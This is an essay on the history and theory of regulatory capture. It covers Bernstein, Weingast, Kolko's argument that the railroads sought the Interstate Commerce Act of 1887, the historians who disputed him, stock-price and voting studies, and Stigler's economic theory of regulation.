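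Bernstein could reply that the new law had started a new cycle, but this makes his theory very hard to refute. If an active commission counts as young, a passive one as old and a reviving one as starting again, almost any history will fit unless Bernstein also specifies how long each stage should last.

Posner suggested a different reason for decline. Legislators take a strong interest in an agency when they create it, but as new problems arise they have less time to supervise it. Adding more legislators would do little to help, because they have to bargain with one another to get anything done, and bargaining is harder in a larger group. On this account, an agency can deteriorate even if the industry does nothing.

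### Can a captured agency recover?

In *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, Weingast (1978) also complained that Bernstein had left out the mechanism, and proposed one based on the incentives of members of Congress. While a consumer movement is strong, members from districts with many consumers can win votes by making an agency enforce the law. Once the agency exists, those voters turn to other problems. The firms stay focused on the agency because its decisions affect each of them directly, and many already belong to trade associations.

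Suppose a member of Congress represents a city of shippers and sits on the committee that oversees a railroad commission. If the shippers stop voting based on railroad rates, protecting them no longer wins the member votes. A colleague from a railroad town, who sits on the committee that funds harbours, wants the commission to go easier on the railroads. The member can agree to this in exchange for a harbour for the city. The commission then becomes friendlier to the railroads, although its staff and procedures have not changed.

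The process can also reverse. If enough shippers start voting on rates again, the city's member has a reason to want strict regulation. Weingast thought the life cycle did not allow for this. That is a little unfair to Bernstein, who expected new duties to revive an old commission, but in Weingast's account an agency can recover without any new law. His examples included the FTC, which spent years protecting small businesses from competition before it returned to enforcing antitrust law and protecting consumers.

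Weingast tested this explanation against the life cycle, and against the view that regulation serves industry from the start, by looking at what Congress paid for. The courts require an agency to support its decisions with substantial evidence. An industry supplies plenty of evidence for its own side, but unorganized consumers supply hardly any, so an agency that wants to rule in their favour has to do the research itself. Congress should therefore give an agency more money for research and analysis when it wants the agency to help consumers.

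Weingast examined the budgets of regulators in five fields and found that his explanation fitted best in four, including the FTC's. None of the three explanations worked for the Food and Drug Administration. He called the results tentative, and they are uneven as evidence against Bernstein. The figures covered only three years for the Consumer Product Safety Commission and five for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Both agencies were new, and Bernstein also expected new agencies to serve the public. The FTC is a much better test because it was already fifty years old in 1964, when Weingast's figures for it began.

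Sabatier (1975), in *Social movements and regulatory agencies*, had already proposed a less pessimistic theory of capture, in which an agency can keep resisting an industry if an organized group of supporters keeps monitoring it and pressing for enforcement. By Weingast's reasoning, such groups are rare because each consumer gains only a little from strict regulation, and gains it whether or not they help pay for the campaign.

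## Why an industry might ask to be regulated

Weingast and Sabatier started with an agency that a public movement had created and asked whether the industry would later win it over. In *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, Kolko (1965) started earlier, with railroad managers who could not keep rates up by private agreement and asked the federal government for help. He called the railroads "the most important single advocates of federal regulation" in those years.

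Kolko conceded that the railroads had not deliberately begun the movement for federal regulation, and that Congress could not have passed a law without support from shippers. Harbeson (1967) set out both concessions at the start of *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, a critical article named after Kolko's book. But Kolko added that shippers disagreed with one another, so the railroads could always find some who would back the bill they preferred. This makes his thesis hard to refute, because even a shipper's support for a law can count as evidence of the railroads' influence.

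### Why the pools failed

Suppose two railroads connect the same two cities, and each carload adds $10 to the expenses of the line that carries it. They form a pool, fix the rate at $20 a carload and agree to carry 500 carloads each. Each line then has $5,000 left to pay for its track and debt. If one secretly refunds $2 a carload, it wins 300 carloads from the other. If both do, they split the traffic evenly again at the lower rate.

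| | Line B keeps to $20 | Line B gives rebates |
|---|---|---|
| Line A keeps to $20 | A $5,000, B $5,000 | A $2,000, B $6,400 |
| Line A gives rebates | A $6,400, B $2,000 | A $4,000, B $4,000 |

Line A earns more by giving rebates whatever line B does, and line B is in the same position. So both give them, and each ends up $1,000 worse off than if both had kept the agreement.

Some pools tried to remove the temptation by requiring a line that carried more than its share of freight to hand over part of the revenue. But the courts would not enforce such contracts, so the line could refuse to pay. Congress could help by making the contracts enforceable or by punishing rebates. In the example, a $3,000 fine that was sure to be imposed would make a rebate unprofitable in every case. A railroad that did not object to high rates could therefore want a law against rebates.

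Albert Fink, who ran the pool of the main eastern lines, wrote in 1876 that voluntary cooperation might not be enough and that the railroads might need some government authority. In 1879 he proposed to a Senate committee that competing railroads set their rates jointly and submit them to a federal commission of experts. Rates the commission approved would become law. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, who admired Kolko's work, retold this and much of Kolko's other evidence in *The Progressive Era*, published by the Mises Institute.

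State regulation gave the railroads another reason to want federal regulation. States had different rules, some of them hostile to the railroads, and no single state could control the rate for a journey across several states. In 1877 a director of the Pennsylvania Railroad proposed in a trade journal that the federal government fix freight and passenger rates and prosecute anyone who departed from them.

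Kolko had described this kind of behaviour more generally in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), a history of business and politics between 1900 and 1916. He argued that mergers had failed to stop competition in many industries, so big firms used politics to get the stability and security they could not get in the market. He called this "political capitalism". Politicians and business leaders mostly agreed about what was good for the country, so political capitalism did not require bribery.

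### The law of 1887

The campaign for the first federal law to regulate railroads began in 1876 with independent oil producers in Pennsylvania, who wanted to stop the rebates that railroads gave to their rival, Standard Oil. Kolko saw the producers as the railroads' allies, and wrote that a lawyer for the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad had apparently drafted their bill. In a 2015 article for Econlib, Robert Bradley and Roger Donway, two free-market writers, traced this claim to an anonymous newspaper column of 1880. The column also reported that the Reading's president had spoken in favour of a later regulation bill, but another paper reported the same day that he had given that bill "one of the severest poundings" yet.

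The congressional hearings of the 1880s provide better evidence. A vice president of the Pennsylvania Railroad told a House committee in 1884 that most railroads would be delighted to have a commission set their rates if it guaranteed them six per cent dividends. Dozens of railroad men testified to the Senate in 1885, and all but one accepted federal regulation in principle.

By 1886 Congress was considering two bills. John Reagan of Texas had written the House bill, which banned pools and left enforcement to the courts. The railroads preferred Senator Cullom's bill, which created a commission and did not explicitly ban pools. The compromise included Cullom's commission and Reagan's ban. The railroads therefore got the commission they wanted, but it could not permit pools, which was the power they most wanted it to have.

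Charles Francis Adams, president of the Union Pacific, had thought the choice of commissioners would matter more than the wording of the law. He wrote to a congressman that with an efficient board "they could work out of it whatever was necessary". President Cleveland chose Thomas Cooley as the first chairman. Cooley was a distinguished judge who had also worked as an arbitrator for Fink's pool. Another commissioner, Aldace Walker, resigned in 1889 to run an association of 22 western railroads that the commissioners had encouraged to agree on rates.

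Rate wars wrecked the association within months. The commission could approve of the railroads' agreements but had no power to enforce them, and rates kept falling in the 1890s. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that such agreements violated the Sherman Antitrust Act. Kolko himself called the years from 1891 to 1897 a "failure of regulation". So the early ICC seems to have been willing to help the railroads but too weak to do much for them.

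Some railroad men would have preferred to have no Interstate Commerce Commission. Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy, asked Richard Olney, a Boston railroad lawyer, about abolishing it. Olney advised against this in December 1892, a few months before he became Cleveland's attorney general. He pointed out that the commission satisfied the public's demand for control, while the courts had left its supervision "almost entirely nominal". He also expected the commission to move closer to the railroads' views as it grew older, and thought it could shield them from "hasty and crude legislation".

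Olney's letter anticipates by sixty years the stage that Bernstein called a commission's old age, but it fits poorly with Kolko's argument that the railroads wanted federal regulation. Fink had wanted a commission strong enough to hold rates up, whereas Olney valued the ICC because it was weak, and he was advising a client who disliked it.

### The laws of 1903, 1906 and 1910

Kolko's case is strongest for the Elkins Act of 1903. He traced it to the Pennsylvania Railroad, whose lawyers drafted it and whose president, Alexander Cassatt, was tired of paying rebates to big shippers. The act gave the railroads tougher rules against rebates and replaced prison sentences with fines, but it did not give them the legal pools they wanted.

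But small shippers also disliked rebates, so the railroads' support for the act doesn't show that it harmed the public. Harbeson accepted that the act made high rates easier to maintain, because a few large competitors can follow one another's prices more easily when nobody is secretly cutting them. Railroads earned more per ton once they stopped paying rebates. But he found no proof that published rates had risen much or that profits had become unreasonable, even though the ICC had little control over rates at the time.

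The Hepburn Act of 1906 is harder to credit to the railroads. When the House voted in 1905 to let the ICC set rates, most railroads opposed the idea and paid for a large publicity campaign against it. *No Place For Law and Economics*, a 2016 history of the controversy, attributes the act to public pressure. Kolko emphasized that Cassatt and some other managers accepted rate regulation, and that many others mainly wanted to be able to appeal to the courts. The final act gave the commission the power over rates that most railroads had fought, but it also benefited them. It let the courts decide how closely to review the commission's orders, and it restricted free passes, which had cost the railroads money.

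President Taft consulted railroad presidents before the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910, and his attorney general drafted a bill that would have let railroads agree on rates under the ICC's supervision. The bill also created a special court to hear appeals from the commission. Congress removed the provision on rate agreements and strengthened the rule on short and long hauls. The railroads got the court, but Congress abolished it in 1913.

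In the 1880s and again in 1910, the railroads asked Congress to legalize rate agreements, and it refused both times. They had enough influence to shape the resulting laws, but not to win on the issue most important to Kolko's mechanism.

### Wanting regulation or settling for it

Bradley and Donway's main objection is that Kolko confused accepting mild regulation with wanting strong regulation. A manager who expects Congress to pass a harsh law may support a gentler one and still prefer none. Adams began his 1885 testimony by recommending a commission that could only investigate and publish its findings. He accepted a commission with more power when senators made clear that this would not be enough. He had also told the congressman that a somewhat stronger commission could head off more extreme demands.

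They also accused Kolko of misquoting Fink. In Kolko's version of Fink's 1882 testimony, legalizing pools was the "first step" Congress should take. Fink had actually said it should be the first step if voluntary efforts failed and the government had to act. He added that it was better for the government "not to interfere at the present stage, and perhaps not at any time".

This is a serious error, but Fink did propose a commission with binding powers in 1879. The House had recently passed a bill banning pools, so even then he may have been trying to prevent something worse. The Pennsylvania director who wrote in 1877 seems to have wanted federal rate-setting for its own sake, and he was not answering a committee's questions. Bradley and Donway also made a mistake when they accused Kolko of altering a quotation from the railroad builder James J. Hill. They withdrew the charge in a correction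 to *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* after finding that he had used a different printing of the text, but still maintained that he had cut the quotation misleadingly.

Other historians doubted that the railroads, or businessmen generally, had a common position. Edward Purcell argued in *Ideas and Interests* (1967) that businessmen's positions depended on how the new national economy affected them, and that many different groups asked the federal government for protection. Lee Benson and Thomas Cochran had each found before Kolko's book that railroad leaders supported regulation somewhat reluctantly, as McCraw noted in *Regulation in America* (1975).

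Albro Martin challenged Kolko's thesis in *Enterprise Denied* (1971), arguing that after 1906 the ICC kept rates so low that the railroads could not raise enough capital, which began their long decline. McCraw thought Martin had given too little weight to the competition that railroads soon faced from trucks, cars and later airlines. Even if Martin was wrong about the cause of the decline, the commission's refusal of most of what the railroads asked for between 1911 and 1917 is a problem for Kolko's thesis.

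Mullin (2000), in *Railroad Revisionists Revisited*, measured what those refusals cost investors. Several of the decisions caused railroad shares to fall significantly compared with the market. When the government took over the railroads in 1917, their shares rose sharply, which suggests that investors thought the existing regulation was very bad for them.

Kolko could answer that an industry can want a law and be disappointed by the results, and the railroads' behaviour supports him. In late 1916, after five years of refusals, their representatives asked Congress to give the federal government exclusive control of railroad regulation. They evidently still thought one regulator in Washington was better than dozens of state commissions. The Transportation Act of 1920, with its supervised pools and fair return, came close to what railroad men had requested in the 1880s.

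### What investors expected in 1887

Share prices may be better evidence of whether railroads stood to gain from regulation than what managers told Congress, because managers may hide what they want, while investors lose money if they misjudge a law. Economists have therefore tested whether railroad shares rose more than the general market would explain when regulation became likely. In *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, Prager (1989) found that the 1887 act raised railroad share prices significantly, and that they fell in the 1890s when courts weakened the ICC. She concluded that this supported Kolko's side of the debate. Investors seem to have disliked the weakness that Olney found useful.

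A rise in share prices doesn't prove that the railroads wanted the act, though. If investors had feared Reagan's bill, they would have welcomed the compromise even if they preferred no law.

The railroads could also have gained without a cartel. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, focused on the rule against charging more for a short haul than for a longer one. In the earlier example, a railroad gained $1,400 by cutting its city rate from $20 to $18 while its rival kept to the agreement. Suppose it also carries 800 carloads from farm towns along the way at $20. Under the rule, it must charge the towns $18 too, and the $1,600 it loses there exceeds its gain from the cut. The rule can therefore lower rates for towns that had been paying more than the cities and still discourage price wars on routes between the cities. The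 railroads' total profits could go up or down, depending on how much freight they gained or lost in each market.

To find out which happened, they followed shares from 1884 to 1888 in five regional groups of railroads and one group of coal-mining companies, which represented shippers who depended on short hauls. After allowing for the market and the state of the economy, they measured unusual returns in two periods: October and November 1886, when the *Wabash* decision made federal regulation more likely, and April and May 1887, when the ICC began work.

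Over the two periods together, coal shares gained 15.8 per cent, southern railroads 13.1 per cent and the main eastern lines 11.0 per cent. The other railroads gained between 2.3 and 4.6 per cent, too little to be statistically reliable. Railroads whose pools had often broken down did not gain the most, though they should have if the act had worked by rescuing failing cartels. Railroads with high returns on capital gained more, which the researchers took as a sign that these lines had more local monopolies. The comparison covers only five groups of railroads, so it is weak evidence about why they gained. The results are stronger evidence that railroads and some of their customers could benefit from the same law.

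The three economists were more cautious in the version published in 1990. They now found that the ICC's early rulings on the short-haul rule had reduced some of the railroads' gains, which did not fit their explanation. The method also has limits. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, applied it to twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that it detected surprisingly little, because investors had usually anticipated the announcements.

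### Who voted for the act

In *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (1989), Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast explained the act as a bargain between the railroads and short-haul shippers. They thought these shippers had more influence in the House and the railroads more in the Senate, so neither could pass a law alone. They tested this on two House votes, the choice between the Reagan and Cullom bills in July 1886 and the final vote in January 1887. For each district, they predicted the representative's vote from measures such as railroad capital, railroad profits and the value of farmland.

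In *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, Poole and Rosenthal (1993) reanalysed the railroad votes and added a measure of each member's general position, based on their votes across all issues. That measure predicted the railroad votes well, and the economic measures added little. The House chose Reagan's bill by 134 votes to 104, and members from the former Confederate states favoured it by 57 to 4. Southerners also tended to oppose big corporations on other issues.

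In the House, the dependable support for regulation came from people the railroads were unlikely to have chosen as allies. Kolko's argument fits the Senate better, which insisted on the commission. Poole and Rosenthal agreed with him on one point, that Congress was already going to pass some kind of law before the *Wabash* decision.

McCraw had reached a similar view of the wider debate in 1975, when he argued that neither capture nor the public interest adequately described a century of American regulation. The evidence on the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 supports his view, since the act helped several groups but disappointed each of them in some way.

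### From Kolko to Stigler

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler turned the idea that industries seek regulation into a general theory. He wrote that industries acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese pointed out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

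McCraw listed Stigler among the Chicago economists whom Kolko had apparently influenced, despite their different politics. Kolko was a socialist who thought regulation served business because business dominated politics, while Stigler distrusted regulation and preferred markets. Posner remarked in 1974 that the capture theory had attracted "an odd mixture" of liberals, Marxists and free-market economists.

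Stigler added an account of what each side trades. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Politicians need votes and money, which an organized industry can supply in return. Its opponents are usually harder to organize. If a rule takes $1 from each of a million customers and gives $100,000 to each of ten firms, the firms have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while a customer would spend more than $1 finding out about the rule. Kolko had described the railroads' motives in detail but had no comparable explanation of why an industry would usually prevail.

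The theory also applies beyond big business. Stigler used it to explain why occupations seek licensing laws, and he tested it on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers who owned trucks wanted high limits, while railroads wanted low ones, especially where their hauls were short and trucks could easily compete. As he expected, limits tended to be higher in states where farmers had more trucks and where railroad hauls were longer.

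Stigler did not think an industry gets everything it wants. Regulation tends to give small firms more influence than they would have in a private cartel, and it lets powerful outsiders take part in decisions. This fits the railroads' experience better than the idea that they simply took control of regulation, but it also makes the theory less precise. Predicting the act of 1887 would require calculating in advance how much the railroads must concede to farmers and shippers, and Stigler gave no way to do this.
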